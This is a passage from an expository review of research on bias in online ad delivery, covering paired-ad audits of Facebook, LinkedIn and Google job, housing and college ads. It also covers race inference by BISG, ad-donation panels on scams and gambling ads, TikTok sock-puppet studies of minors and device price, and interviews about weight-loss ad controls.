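Competition can still magnify a small difference in predicted clicks, as in the earlier warehouse example. A paired-ad audit can therefore show that Facebook treated two ads differently, but the gap between their audiences does not measure the gap between Facebook's predictions.

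### Budgets, pictures and jobs on Facebook

Ali and colleagues spent more than $8,500 on hundreds of ads. To test whether budget affects who sees an ad, they ran one ad at $1, $2, $5, $10, $20 and $50 a day and changed nothing else. Men made up over 55% of the people who saw the ad at very low budgets and under 45% at high budgets. The pattern held whether they targeted all American users or lists built from random phone numbers.

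This fits Lambrecht and Tucker's explanation. If women cost more to reach, an advertiser spending a dollar a day will lose most of the auctions for them. A small firm's job ad could then reach relatively fewer women than a large firm's, even with the same text and audience settings.

Ali and colleagues then held the budget constant and varied the content. An ad for bodybuilding reached an audience that was over 75% male on average, while one for cosmetics reached an audience that was over 90% female. When they stripped both ads down to a link and a blank image, the audience was 48% male for the bodybuilding ad and 40% male for the cosmetics ad. Adding the headline and text made little difference, but adding the picture brought back the full skew.

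In another test, the researchers ran both ads for about six and a half hours and then swapped the pictures. Within an hour, the proportions of men and women seeing each ad had reversed. Men's and women's click rates had not changed significantly, so viewers' reactions are unlikely to explain the reversal.

Ali and colleagues tested whether software was analysing the pictures. They took five images that stereotypically appeal to men and five that stereotypically appeal to women, and made 98% transparent copies, which looked like plain white squares on Facebook. They ran the originals, the copies and truly blank images with identical text and links. Among all American users, the masculine images reached audiences that were about 58% male, compared with about 44% for the feminine images. On the phone-number lists, the shares were closer, at 43% and 39%.

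Facebook delivered the near-transparent copies in almost the same way as the originals. The copies all looked like white squares, so people could not have responded to them differently. The differences in delivery must therefore have come from automated analysis of the image files. Ali and colleagues do not know how that analysis worked. They had also chosen reach as the ads' objective, so they had not asked Facebook to find people likely to click.

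They also advertised eleven kinds of job, using the same target audience and bidding strategy for each. The ad for every job had five versions, showing a white man, a white woman, a Black man, a Black woman, or no people. In the most extreme cases, the people who saw the ads were 90% male and 72% white for lumber jobs, 85% female for supermarket cashier jobs, and 75% Black for taxi driver jobs. Most of the differences between pairs of jobs remained statistically significant after correcting for the 55 comparisons.

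Ali and colleagues' evidence is stronger on gender than on race. Facebook reports viewers' gender directly, but the researchers had to infer race from location, and they ran the job ads on only one arrangement of cities. If people in one part of North Carolina were more interested in lumber work, this could have looked like a racial difference.

They avoided the problem with their housing ads by also running them on a flipped audience. The audience for luxury rentals was an estimated 27% white, while the audience for cheap houses to buy was 49% white. A generic ad linking to Google reached about the same mix as the luxury rentals, so the unusual result was the high white share for cheap houses. Gender made little difference to the housing ads.

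Ali and colleagues point out that a Facebook user can do little about such a skew. People can see newspaper ads aimed at others by buying a newspaper those others read. Facebook users can remove some of the interests the company has inferred about them, but not a negative inference, such as that they are "not interested in working at a lumber yard".

### Could interest or qualifications explain it?

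The same study included ads for lists of the year's best albums. The audience was 80% white for country music, 13% white for hip-hop and 45% white for a general list. Ali and colleagues accept that the system may have been matching ads to interested users as intended, if Black and white users differ in their musical tastes. A platform could defend its delivery of job ads in the same way, by arguing that more men want to be lumberjacks or have the skills. This defence could matter in court, because American employment law allows advertisers to prefer people with the qualifications a job requires.

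Imana and colleagues tested the defence's claim about qualifications. They paired ads for the same kind of job at two employers, one with a more male workforce than the other. A person who can deliver pizza for Domino's can also deliver groceries for Instacart, so differences in skill should affect both ads equally. People in the audience didn't need to be qualified, as long as each was as qualified for one job as for the other.

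In February 2021, Imana and colleagues ran three such pairs on Facebook and LinkedIn, with three audiences for each pair and a budget of $50 per ad. They used neutral text and images, and chose conversions, such as job applications, as the objective. They then repeated the Facebook tests with reach as the objective. The table gives the number of runs, out of three, in which the two ads' audiences differed significantly by gender.

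| Job | Employers, with women's share of relevant staff | Facebook, conversions | Facebook, reach | LinkedIn, conversions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery driver | Domino's (2%), Instacart (over 50%) | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Software engineer | Nvidia (at most 19%), Netflix (35%) | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Sales associate | Leith Automotive (17.9%), Reeds Jewelers (62%) | 3 | 2 | 1 |

The figures for the two sales employers are averages for car dealerships and jewellery shops. The figure for Domino's comes from a British report on pay, although the ads were for jobs in North Carolina. Facebook's delivery followed the make-up of the existing workforces. The Domino's ad reached a higher proportion of men than the Instacart ad, and the Netflix ad reached a higher proportion of women than the Nvidia ad.

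The gaps were smaller but did not disappear when Imana and colleagues chose reach as the ads' objective. An advertiser who chooses applications instead may therefore increase the skew.

LinkedIn's results look much better, and the one significant result there may have been chance. Even if LinkedIn's delivery had no skew, nine independent tests would produce at least one false positive about 37% of the time. But these tests were less likely to detect a skew. LinkedIn does not report viewers' gender, so Imana and colleagues inferred it from county, choosing men from half of North Carolina's counties and women from the other half. LinkedIn hides figures for counties with two or fewer viewers, which left between 31% and 44% of impressions without a known gender in one set of runs.

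In one of those runs, women accounted for 49% of the identifiable impressions for Domino's and 54% for Instacart. The gap is in the expected direction, but with about 900 impressions it would have needed to be between six and seven points to be significant. LinkedIn may have had a small skew that the audit missed.

The design controls for qualifications but not for interest. Women may prefer delivering groceries to delivering pizza, in which case Facebook's predictions could have been accurate. Imana and colleagues would not excuse the skew on that basis, because a preference inferred from past behaviour is not a qualification for the job. But because the audit didn't measure what users wanted, a regulator can't use it to determine whether Facebook needed to correct a mistaken prediction or stop acting on an accurate one.

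### The same test with colleges

*Auditing for Racial Discrimination in the Delivery of Education Ads* (Imana, Korolova and Heidemann, 2024) used a similar design to look for racial skew, pairing for-profit colleges with public ones. Black students make up 25% of enrolment at American for-profit colleges and 14% at public ones. Other research has associated for-profit colleges with more loan defaults and lower earnings, so the concern is that Black users see too many of these ads.

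The three pairs were Strayer University with Colorado State, American InterContinental with Fort Hays State, and Monroe College with Arizona State. All six schools offered part-time online degrees, and none was very selective. Each audience had 15,000 Black and 15,000 white voters from North Carolina, and each ad ran for 24 hours on a budget of $50. With neutral pictures of a campus or logo, the for-profit college's ad reached a higher proportion of Black users in all six tests (three pairs, each with a normal and a flipped audience). The difference was significant in all but one test of American InterContinental and Fort Hays State, the pair whose student bodies differed least in racial makeup.

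The skew grew when Imana and colleagues used pictures from the colleges' own ads. They chose a Black face for each for-profit college and a white face for each public one, because the colleges' ads mostly followed that pattern. For Strayer and Colorado State, the gap rose from 7 to 11 percentage points in one comparison. All three pairs now showed a significant skew. Part of this larger gap came from the advertisers, because the colleges had chosen the pictures.

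Imana and colleagues also paired ads for three private universities, all of which had faced legal scrutiny over their marketing or recruitment, with ads for public universities. Black users made up 52% of the audience for DeVry University's ad and 44% for its public counterpart's. Ads for Grand Canyon and Keiser also reached a higher proportion of Black users than those for their public counterparts. The skew was significant for two of the three pairs. The college-ad study later became the basis of a lawsuit.

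Another set of tests shows why the second ad matters. Imana and colleagues used viewers' state, Florida or North Carolina, to tell Black viewers from white ones. In one case, the audience for a for-profit college's ad was 52% Black, but rose to 70% when they swapped which state represented which group. A study of that ad alone could have reported very different levels of skew depending on how it assigned the states.

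Differences in users' interests are harder to rule out as an explanation for colleges than for delivery jobs. Strayer's students are 79% Black and Colorado State's are 7% Black, so Black users may be more likely to know a Strayer graduate or recognise the name. Imana and colleagues tried to reduce this effect by avoiding elite colleges and choosing people at random from places with no particular tie to the colleges. They also argue that under disparate impact doctrine, a large racial difference in the outcome can shift the burden of justifying it to the platform. Meta would then have to show that familiarity explained the gap and was an acceptable reason for it.

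### Removing gender and race from the data

Special Ad Audiences, Facebook's 2019 substitute for lookalike audiences, let researchers test whether withholding sensitive data prevents skew. The tool ignored age, gender, ZIP code, relationship status, religious views, school, political views and interests.

Sapiezynski, Ghosh and colleagues (2019), in *Algorithms that "Don't See Color"*, compared Facebook's lookalike tool with Special Ad Audiences. They built lists of voters with known proportions of men and women, gave each list to both tools, and ran the same ad to the resulting audiences. They advertised Google's search engine because Facebook automatically detected job ads and would have blocked the researchers from using the lookalike tool for one. When the original list contained only women, the ad reached an audience that was 96.1% female through the lookalike tool and 91.2% female through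 Special Ad Audiences. Removing gender and the other traits had reduced the proportion of women by only about five percentage points.

For race, Sapiezynski and colleagues used Facebook's estimates of audience size, so they didn't need to run any ads. In their worked example, an advertiser can reach 81,000 people on a list of white voters and 397,000 people in a lookalike audience. When the advertiser excludes the white voters, the lookalike audience falls to 360,000. The 37,000 people removed must have been in both groups, so the lookalike audience contained about 46% of the reachable white voters. Repeating this with a list of Black voters shows whether the tool favoured one race. The researchers found that both tools carried over some of the racial make-up of the original list.

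Sapiezynski and colleagues then imagined an employer looking for people like its current staff, and used a list of Facebook employees. The resulting Special Ad Audience was heavily weighted towards men aged 25 to 34. They see the skew as a natural result of how such complex systems work, and do not accuse Facebook of building the tool badly or breaking its settlement.

*How Facebook's Advertising Algorithms Can Discriminate By Race and Ethnicity*, published in Technology Science, tested both tools in January 2020 and January 2021. Both again produced audiences with more African Americans or more white people, depending on which group dominated the original list. The study also found that some replacements for racial categories were more precise than the originals. An interest in "African-American Culture", which advertisers could still select in 2021, included 75% fewer white users than the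 "African American (US)" category that Facebook had removed the year before.

### When auditors have to guess race

Only a few American states publish voters' race. Elsewhere, auditors can estimate it with Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which uses a person's surname and where they live to calculate the probability that they belong to each racial group. *Auditing for Bias in Ad Delivery Using Inferred Demographic Attributes* (Imana, Korolova and Heidemann, 2024) examined how mistakes in these estimates affect a paired-ad audit.

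Researchers applied BISG to 100,000 North Carolina voters and assigned each voter a race if its probability passed 50%. About 47% of the people classified as Black were actually white, and about 14% of those classified as white were actually Black. Errors like these make a difference in ad delivery look smaller than it is, because each of the auditor's groups includes misclassified people. If a platform showed an ad to 8.7% of Black people and 11.3% of white people, an auditor with these error rates would measure a gap of only about one percentage point instead of 2.6.

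Imana and colleagues proved that, under their assumptions, such errors always make a real skew look smaller and never create one where none exists. In simulations with an audience of 10,000, an auditor who ignored the errors missed skews in which Black people saw the ad between 8% and 26% less often than they would have under neutral delivery. A larger audience or a stricter threshold narrowed this range, but both cost more. Imana and colleagues also developed a correction that uses the known error rates to estimate the true numbers of Black and white viewers. In simulation, an auditor who used it detected the missed skews, but the researchers had not yet tried it on live ads.

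The proof assumes that BISG's errors are unrelated to how the platform selects people, which may not hold in practice. Matthew, Miller and Tucker (2024), in *Algorithmic Bias and Historical Injustice*, studied a different racial proxy, the "ethnic affinity" groups that Facebook inferred from users' activity. In August 2017 they ran ads that reached more than 531,000 people. Ads aimed at the African American group reached more people in states where slavery was legal in 1861, even after the researchers accounted for the size of the local Black population. They attribute this to Facebook identifying Black users more easily in those states, because the cultural content Black users engaged with differed more from what other users engaged with.

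A proxy like this identifies some Black people more reliably than others. Matthew and colleagues warn that an audit can miss unequal treatment if the proxy mostly identifies better-off members of a group, and can report a gap that does not exist for the group as a whole if it mostly identifies worse-off members. Comparing two ads protects against this only when the errors affect both ads equally. If BISG is best at identifying Black people in segregated neighbourhoods, and Meta's models show one of the ads more often in those neighbourhoods, the measured skew could be too large.

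The same problem affects Meta's own Variance Reduction System (VRS), which has adjusted the delivery of American housing ads since January 2023 and of job and credit ads since later that year. VRS uses BISG to estimate the racial make-up of an ad's audience, with the same 50% threshold. Imana and colleagues found no evidence in Meta's published account that VRS corrects for the errors.

### Repeat tests and other platforms

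Researchers have found content-related skew on Facebook several times, using different ads. According to Imana and colleagues, the organisation AlgorithmWatch replicated Ali and colleagues' findings with European audiences in 2020 and also examined how Google delivered job ads. Imana's team found gender skew in job ads in 2021 and racial skew in college ads in 2023 and 2024. Other audits have found that Facebook's delivery algorithms affect who sees ads about politics and climate change.

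The 2019 and 2021 job results are a less certain guide to current job ads in the United States, because both studies came before VRS. VRS doesn't cover college ads, and Imana's team ran the college tests after Meta had introduced VRS for housing.

Evidence from Google Search is more recent but weaker. For *Into the Unknown*, Corpus and Koenecke worked with a state agency that advertised help for people starting businesses and wanted to reach equal numbers of men and women. Over 31 weeks in 2024, a campaign set to maximise clicks reached a 55% male audience, counting only people whose gender Google had inferred. An otherwise identical campaign, set to maximise useful actions on the agency's website, reached a 49% male audience, with no consistent skew from week to week.

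Men clicked on the first campaign's ads more often than women did, which may be why Google showed the ads to men more often. But the data came from a real campaign rather than a paired-ad audit, so Corpus and Koenecke could not isolate the cause. Search ads appear only when somebody types a relevant phrase, and men may have made more of those searches. When Corpus and Koenecke later targeted men and women separately, women cost more to reach, as Lambrecht and Tucker had suggested was the case on Facebook.

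Two audits look at TikTok. *The DSA's Blind Spot* (2026) examines the profiling of minors and advertising to them, and *From Scroll to Sale* (2026) compares ads by how users interact with posts and by the price of their devices. There is still little research on traits like these. *The DSA's Blind Spot* notes that audits have concentrated on a few platforms, on Western countries (particularly the United States) and on English-language data.

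### Few ads and no outcomes

These audits cover few ads. Ali and colleagues tested eleven kinds of job, and Imana's team tested three pairs of employers and six pairs of colleges. Ali and colleagues say their lumber ads may not be typical even of lumber ads. Auditors also tend to choose ads where they expect a skew, such as jobs held mostly by men, so the results can't show how common skew is among all job ads. Testing more ads would be expensive. The 2021 job-ad audit cost nearly $5,000, and an earlier audit of political ads cost up to $13,000.

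The audiences were also limited. The tests of race relied on registered voters whose accounts the platform could match to the uploaded list. They compared only Black and white people, and the tests of gender compared only men and women. LinkedIn matched about 12% of the names that Imana and colleagues uploaded. Most countries do not publish voter records like North Carolina's, so auditors elsewhere can test for gender skew on Facebook far more easily than for racial skew.

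Auditors also see only totals, so they can show that Facebook's system responded to an ad's picture or employer, but not which data led it to do so. Meta could find out, and could run the same comparison on thousands of real campaigns, including those of large employers whose past ads have given its models far more training data.

The audits measured who saw an ad, but not who then applied, got a job, enrolled in a college or moved into a home. A person who missed one $50 ad may have found the same job on a recruitment site, or may never have wanted it. But if employers rely mainly on Facebook, a gap of a few percentage points in who sees the ads, repeated across many campaigns, could keep a large number of people from applying. Estimating that loss would require data on applications and hiring, which the platforms' ad reports do not contain.

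## What records of the ads people receive show

A paired-ad audit can show that a warehouse ad reached fewer women than men, but not what a particular woman saw instead, which might have been an ad for shoes, a college course or a fake investment scheme. To find that out, researchers have to collect ads from the people who receive them.

Muhammad Ali, who led the 2019 experiments on Facebook, argued for doing this in *Measuring and Mitigating Bias and Harm in Personalized Advertising*. Ali (2021) described two possible harms, which are that some groups may see fewer opportunities and that some may see more low-quality or predatory offers. Someone who misses job ads needs to see more of them, but someone who sees many scams needs to see fewer, and showing the same scams to everyone else would help nobody.

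### Three ways to collect ads

In an ad-donation panel, volunteers install a browser extension that copies the ads on their screens, and they tell the researchers details such as their age, race and income. The researchers can then see the whole mix of ads that each person receives from all advertisers, which no advertiser's report contains. But volunteers may differ from other users, and extensions for desktop browsers miss the ads in phone apps.

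Researchers can also create automated accounts that imitate users, often called sock puppets. Unlike two volunteers, two such accounts can be identical except for their stated age. The accounts also record promotional videos posted outside the platform's ad system. But they have no friends or past purchases, and the platform may detect their odd behaviour. *From Scroll to Sale* reports that TikTok blocked an account from following anyone, so the researchers had to drop following from their tests.

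Platforms' public ad libraries cover far more ads than any panel, but they report viewers separately for each ad, so they can't show which ads any one person saw. For ads about elections and social issues, Meta publishes the make-up of the audience and, since May 2022, the advertiser's targeting choices (*Fifty Shades of Greenwashing*, 2025). Meta finds these ads partly by asking advertisers to declare them. *Political Advertising on Facebook During the 2022 Australian Federal Election* (2025) cites an estimate that Meta's systems miss 92.3% of undeclared political ads in the EU. TikTok's library has a similar gap because it lists creators' paid partnerships only if the creators label them.

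### Who sees more scams and clickbait

In the most detailed panel study, *Problematic Advertising and its Disparate Exposure on Facebook*, Ali, Goetzen and colleagues (2023) followed 132 American Facebook users for three months each between November 2021 and September 2022. They collected 88,509 different ads, randomly sampled up to 200 per person per month, and had coders sort the resulting 32,587 ads. To decide whether an ad was deceptive, the coders visited the advertiser's website and read reviews of the business.

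The researchers called four kinds of ad "problematic": deceptive ads, clickbait, ads that appeared to break Facebook's rules (such as those for unsafe diet supplements), and ads on sensitive subjects such as loans, gambling and weight loss. Participants disliked all four significantly more often than ads for everyday products.

Problematic ads made up 12% of the ads the average participant saw, but some participants saw far more of them than others. Of the 132 participants, 36 received 80% of all showings of deceptive ads, while the same share of showings for everyday products was spread across 60 participants.

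Ali and colleagues then used regression to estimate how the share varied with each trait while holding the others constant. The share was about 12% for a white man born in 1980 or later without a degree. It was 5.1 percentage points higher for people born before 1980, who saw more clickbait and 1.1 points more deceptive ads. Black participants saw 1.3 points more clickbait than white participants. These differences are small in a whole feed, but the increase in deceptive ads for older people was large relative to the share of such ads in the sample, which was under 2%.

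The share of problematic ads was 6.4 percentage points lower for women than for men, mostly because women saw fewer financial ads. The financial category included loans at very high interest rates, but also savings accounts and ordinary credit, so women may have avoided bad offers, missed useful ones, or both.

A larger Australian panel showed a similar problem with gambling ads, which went disproportionately to socioeconomically vulnerable people. *When Ads Become Profiles* (Chen, Tag and colleagues, 2025) analysed 435,314 showings of ads to 891 Facebook users, collected from 2021 to 2023. It measured what proportion of each group saw any gambling ads and how many its members saw on average, then adjusted for the other recorded traits. The analysis doesn't separate the gambling companies' targeting from Facebook's delivery. The panel was also unusual, in that about three-quarters of its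 members had a degree and only 28 supported the Liberal–National Coalition, one of Australia's two main political forces.

Chen and colleagues also used a language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, to predict each user's traits from their ads alone. It predicted gender correctly for 75% of users and the right one of seven age brackets for 41%, compared with 64% and 21% for always choosing the panel's most common answer. For party preference, it scored 40%, compared with 37% for always choosing Labor, and for exact income bracket it did worse than always choosing the most common bracket. The ads therefore reflected age strongly, gender to some extent, and politics only a little. Chen and colleagues warn that a malicious browser extension could use the same method to profile people without their knowledge.

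### Separating targeting from delivery

Ali and colleagues could partly separate the advertiser's choices from Facebook's because they also collected the targeting information behind the "Why am I seeing this?" button. For 21% of the ads, the advertiser had kept the default setting, which made every adult in the United States eligible. Targeting could not have caused a skew in who saw these ads.

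Older participants still saw more problematic ads in this group, by 7.7 points, and clickbait accounted for more than half of the difference. Advertisers also contributed to the overall pattern, because those who chose an age range for deceptive ads or clickbait included older people more often than advertisers of everyday products did.

If older people click on clickbait more often, the auction could show them more of it without anyone at Facebook intending this. With scams, an accurate prediction of who will click does more harm than a mistaken one, because the ad then reaches the people most likely to fall for it.

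Advertisers who use default targeting still influence delivery through their choice of picture, objective and budget, and Ali and colleagues had no data on budgets. Their conclusions about race are also uncertain. Their comparison of all ads with untargeted ads doesn't show that targeting caused Black participants to see more clickbait. They attribute the difference to targeting because it was not statistically significant among untargeted ads, but the estimate fell only from 1.3 points to 1.1, and it became less precise because there were fewer ads to analyse. Hispanic participants saw 2.8 points more deceptive ads among the untargeted ones, but this estimate is based on 16 people and was one of 36 in that analysis.

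An ad library allows the same kind of test on many more ads. *Gender-based discrepancies in the algorithmic delivery of political ads on social media* (Bär, Corso and colleagues, 2026) covers more than 110,000 Facebook and Instagram ads from the 2024 European Parliament elections, in 25 countries. The researchers looked at ads that didn't target either gender, and adjusted for content, competition, age targeting and country. Men's share of an ad's viewers minus women's was 6.2 percentage points higher for populist parties than for others, which means that men's share was about 3.1 points higher.

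In Sweden, where the contrast was especially large, men made up 71% of the audience for far-right parties' ads and 44% for far-left parties'. Bär and colleagues say the association may reflect bias in Meta's delivery. But the parties wrote their own ads and may have differed in ways the adjustments missed. The library also can't show whether men were more interested in the ads.

### Opportunities are harder to count

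In the American panel, ads for jobs, homes and courses made up about 4.5% of the ads seen by white men under about 40 without a degree. The share was 3.8 percentage points higher for Black participants than for white ones, and 3.4 points higher for graduates than for people without a degree.

The "opportunities" category grouped scholarships, gig work, flats and degree programmes together regardless of quality. It would have included the for-profit college ads that Facebook showed disproportionately to Black users in the paired-ad audits. Someone could therefore see more "opportunities" and still receive worse offers. Advertisers also targeted these ads more narrowly than most. The median audience eligible for an opportunity ad was about 37 million people, compared with 118 million for everyday products, so advertisers may have had more influence over who saw them.

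Chen and colleagues treat missed opportunities as a separate harm, which they call "opportunity exclusion", and measure it by counting the education and career ads people receive. This count also can't show which job ads a person was eligible to receive but didn't. Panels are therefore better at finding people who see too many scam ads than people who miss good offers.

### Advertising to minors on TikTok

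Article 28(2) of the European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) forbids platforms to show ads based on profiling to anyone they know "with reasonable certainty" to be a minor. Profiling means using personal data to evaluate or predict things about a person, such as their interests. But under the DSA, something counts as an ad only if the platform is paid to promote it. If a cosmetics brand pays a TikTok creator to praise a lipstick and TikTok receives nothing for promoting the video, the ban doesn't apply.

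For *The DSA's Blind Spot*, researchers in Slovakia measured how much commercial content escapes the ban in this way. In December 2025 they ran pairs of automated accounts through internet connections in Germany. The two accounts in each pair had the same gender and the same interest (beauty, fitness, gaming or politics), but one had a stated age of 16 or 17 and the other 20 or 21. The accounts spent a day searching for their topic, then an hour a day for ten days watching TikTok's main feed. They watched, liked and bookmarked every video on their topic and skipped the rest.

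A vision-language model then sorted the videos. "Formal" ads were bought through TikTok. "Disclosed" ads were promotional videos that the creator or brand had labelled, and "undisclosed" ads were promotional videos without a label. The model agreed with human checkers on the type of ad about 90% of the time. It did poorly on political videos, so the researchers dropped that pair, leaving 7,095 videos, 1,346 of them ads.

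The researchers measured profiling by taking the share of an account's ads that matched its interest and subtracting the share on the same topic among ads shown to accounts of the same age group with other interests. For formal ads, the difference for adults was between 10 and 16 percentage points. The three minors' accounts received only 28 formal ads in total, while the adults' accounts received 515. The researchers found no consistent profiling of minors in these ads and concluded that TikTok complied with the ban. This is weak evidence of compliance, because a sample of 28 ads is large enough to reveal only the most extreme profiling.

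The results for disclosed and undisclosed ads, which fall outside the ban, were very different:

| Interest | Minor's ads that matched it | Other minors' ads on that topic | Difference for the minor, in points | Difference for the adult, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beauty | 136 of 148 | 5 of 89 | 86 | 60 |
| Fitness | 40 of 45 | 10 of 192 | 84 | 67 |
| Gaming | 41 of 44 | 0 of 193 | 93 | 87 |

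Of the 237 ads of this kind that the minors' accounts received, only 14 had a label. Undisclosed ads made up 84% of all the advertising shown to those accounts. Ads of all kinds made up about 5% of the videos for the minor interested in fitness and 6% for the one interested in gaming, compared with 23% and 24% for adults with the same interests. But the share was slightly higher for the minor interested in beauty (26%) than for the matching adult (23%). The researchers highlight this result because other studies have linked appearance-related content to poorer body image in adolescent girls.

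The differences in the table are too large for labelling mistakes to explain. But they probably overstate what a typical teenager would experience, because each account had only one interest and engaged with every video that matched it. They also don't show that TikTok favours promotional videos. TikTok recommends all kinds of videos based on a user's interests, so an account that likes gaming videos will presumably get more of them, whether or not somebody paid the creator. The legal gap exists either way, because TikTok is using a minor's behaviour to choose commercial content.

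The researchers want EU law to define advertising by its commercial purpose, regardless of who is paid, and to extend the ban on profiling minors to all advertising under that definition. They also want platforms to find and label undisclosed ads. An EU directive on unfair commercial practices already prohibits hidden marketing, but it doesn't require platforms to prevent the profiling of minors.

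On 11 November 2026, the European Commission proposed a Digital Fairness Act, which would replace that directive. Its targets include profiling and influencers, according to the Italian trade publication Engage's *Digital Fairness Act, stretta Ue sulla pubblicità digitale* (2026). The proposal relies heavily on another, the EU KIDS Act, as EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) explains. Neither proposal is law yet, so the gap remains.

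### Likes, shares and the price of a phone

*From Scroll to Sale*, published in October 2026, reports two experiments on what affects the number and kind of ads that adults see on TikTok. The researchers ran 56 automated accounts in March and April 2026 and recorded 80,169 videos, of which 30% were ads.

The first experiment used 32 accounts on cheap phones. Some only scrolled, while the others also liked, commented on or shared a random 10% of videos. Ads made up 25.7% of the videos shown to accounts that only scrolled, 25.9% for those that commented, 30.8% for those that liked and 35.2% for those that shared. The increases for liking and sharing were statistically significant. The result for commenting may not apply well to real users, because the accounts posted only random emojis, which TikTok may have treated as unusual behaviour.

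TikTok accounts that interacted with more ads also received more ads. This doesn't show that interacting with ads caused TikTok to show more of them, since an account that interacts with one video in ten will interact with more ads whenever it is shown more ads.

In the second experiment, the researchers used phone price as a stand-in for income. Advertisers could do the same, because TikTok lets them target people by device price. The researchers ran 24 accounts on phones costing $80, $499 and $924, with stated ages of 26 or 46 and typically male or female names. All the accounts liked, commented and shared in proportions taken from real users.

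Ads made up 33.9% of videos on the cheapest phone, 31.5% on the middle one and 29.1% on the most expensive. Accounts on the $924 phone received an estimated 80 fewer ads each than those on the $80 phone, but the relationship between price and the number of ads was not statistically significant (p = 0.11). With only eight accounts per phone, the experiment could easily have missed a real difference of that size. The younger accounts received about 89 more ads than the older ones, which was significant, but the difference between accounts with male and female names was not. The categories of ads did not differ significantly by phone, age or gender.

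The phones did receive ads with different discounts. Among ads that mentioned a discount, the median was 45% on the cheapest phone, 28.5% on the mid-priced one and 20% on the most expensive. These differences weren't tested statistically. They also don't show whether bigger discounts meant lower prices, because many of the ads didn't say what the product cost. And there was only one model of phone at each price, so TikTok or its advertisers could have been responding to the model and not to what it suggested about the owner's income.

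## What studies of users show about control over ads

Panels and automated accounts can record which ads arrive, but not whether people understand why an ad appeared or whether they wanted it. To learn that, researchers have to interview users, or change the ads users see and ask how they respond.

### Guessing why an ad appeared

People have a poor memory for the ads they see, so they are unlikely to notice a pattern in them. Lam, Pandit and colleagues (2023), in *Sociotechnical Audits*, recorded the ads in the browsers of 244 Americans for two weeks and tested their memory of them. After the first week, participants recognised 41% of the ads they had seen and claimed to remember 21% of the ads they hadn't. They may have seen some of the latter on their phones, which the study didn't cover.

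People also have to guess why they see an ad. For *The Distressing Ads That Persist*, Gak, Olojo and Salehi (2022) interviewed 21 adults with histories of body stigma, dieting and disordered eating. When the researchers asked why a typical weight-loss ad might have reached them, participants mentioned their searches, their age and gender, and the accounts they followed. One 25-year-old believed that the ads still drew on what she had done online at 15, when her eating disorder became serious.

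She may be right, but an advertiser that simply selected women in their twenties would have reached her too. Gak and colleagues list the persistence of old data as one of three features of targeted advertising that cause harm. They base this on what participants believed, and had no records of the data that platforms actually used.

The buttons that explain ads are supposed to replace this guesswork. Milano, Mittelstadt and colleagues argue in *Epistemic fragmentation poses a threat to the governance of online targeting* that these buttons don't explain how targeting really works. Their argument relies on a 2018 test of Facebook's explanations by Andreou and colleagues, which predates the automated tools that now choose most of an ad's audience.

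Automation makes even an accurate explanation of the advertiser's choices less useful. About one-fifth of the ads in Ali and colleagues' American panel were open to every adult in the country. From an accurate explanation of the targeting for these ads, users would learn only that they are adults in the United States. To explain why one adult saw the ad and another didn't, Meta would have to describe its prediction about the user and the competing bids.

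According to research by Kim, Barasz and John (2019), cited by Milano and colleagues, franker explanations can also hurt the advertiser if they reveal that it used information the user considers unacceptable and the user doesn't fully trust the platform. Platforms therefore have a commercial reason to keep explanations vague.

### Trying to stop weight-loss ads

Gak and colleagues interviewed 21 people between December 2020 and March 2021. They recruited mainly from Reddit forums about Intuitive Eating, an approach that teaches people to eat when they are hungry instead of following diets. Seventeen participants were women, and all 21 were between 19 and 35. The researchers showed them six comic strips, each about a way to respond to a distressing ad, and asked which responses they had tried and what had worked.

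Participants most often responded by muting, blocking or reporting ads, but said that this had achieved little. One who had hidden an ad thought she might not have seen that exact ad again, but similar ones kept appearing. This would be expected if the button removed only that ad and did not change the prediction that she would respond to others like it.

Some participants thought reporting worked better. One had reported every weight-loss ad as offensive and believed she then saw fewer of them. But another found that none of the reasons on the form matched her own. She wanted to say that an ad made her uncomfortable without accusing the advertiser of doing something wrong. Others used social media less or installed ad blockers, though one pointed out her blocker didn't work on her phone or television.

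Participants also thought the software couldn't distinguish Intuitive Eating from dieting. They followed anti-diet accounts and got diet ads, apparently because both kinds of content use the same words. If so, following these accounts to help their recovery exposed them to more diet ads.

The ads had serious effects on some users. One woman took up intermittent fasting after an ad led her to a quiz that asked when she had last been at her "ideal weight". Another, too young to buy weight-loss pills herself, got them through an older friend and had physical side effects.

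These interviews show how the controls can fail someone who badly needs them, but not how often this happens. Gak and colleagues recruited people who had already thought critically about diet culture, because others might not recognise the harm. *Recovery in a disordered world*, a survey by the British charity Beat of 182 people with experience of eating disorders, found that 64% felt personally targeted by harmful ads. Its respondents may also have been unusually concerned about the subject.

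Users also can't judge whether an ad control worked. Someone who hides ten weight-loss ads and then sees five more doesn't know how many she would have seen if she had hidden none. Researchers could measure the effect by running pairs of automated accounts with the same interests and having only one account in each pair hide every weight-loss ad.

Respondents to Beat's survey asked for a clear way to opt out of targeted weight-loss ads, and some wanted a ban on ads for slimming pills and diet apps. Pinterest went further in July 2021 and prohibited all weight-loss ads. A ban protects people who would never find an opt-out setting, but it also removes the ads for people who want them.

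### Complaints depend on seeing what others see

Gak's participants could see the ads they objected to, but Milano and colleagues argue that personalisation makes many other problems hard for anyone to notice. Advertising regulators have traditionally relied on complaints, mostly from concerned third parties rather than the people most at risk. For example, a financial adviser might report an ad for a fraudulent tax scheme, or a teacher might report a fashion ad that exploits teenagers' worries about their bodies.

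An adviser or a teacher can complain about a harmful ad on someone else's behalf only if they see it. Readers of a printed newspaper know that they all see the same ads. Online, an ad for a fraudulent scheme may appear only to people in financial difficulty. Milano and colleagues call this "epistemic fragmentation", because nobody knows which ads other people receive and so nobody can complain for them.

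They distinguish four kinds of harm. In each case, the person affected may have no reason to complain:

| Harm | Example | Why the person may not complain |
|---|---|---|
| Bad content | A car ad that uses a sexist stereotype | The ad reaches people who agree with the stereotype |
| Exploitative context | Gambling ads for people with an interest in gambling | They may like the ads |
| Omission of essential content | A public health warning that never arrives | They don't know that the warning exists |
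| Deprived context | A jobseeker who gets no ads for local jobs | They don't know what others received |

Better explanations don't solve this, because Ann could read an accurate explanation of every ad on her screen and still not learn that the ad for the warehouse job went to Ben. Milano and colleagues add that if people have to study their ads to protect themselves, they lose some of the time that relevant ads were supposed to save them.

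Regulators can also look for problems themselves. Britain's Advertising Standards Authority has used automated profiles posing as children to check what ads children see. Milano and colleagues object that this kind of monitoring is expensive and that finding missing ads would require a large record of who saw which ads, including sensitive data about viewers. Such monitoring also leaves platforms and regulators to decide what counts as harmful, although ideas about harm change through public debate.

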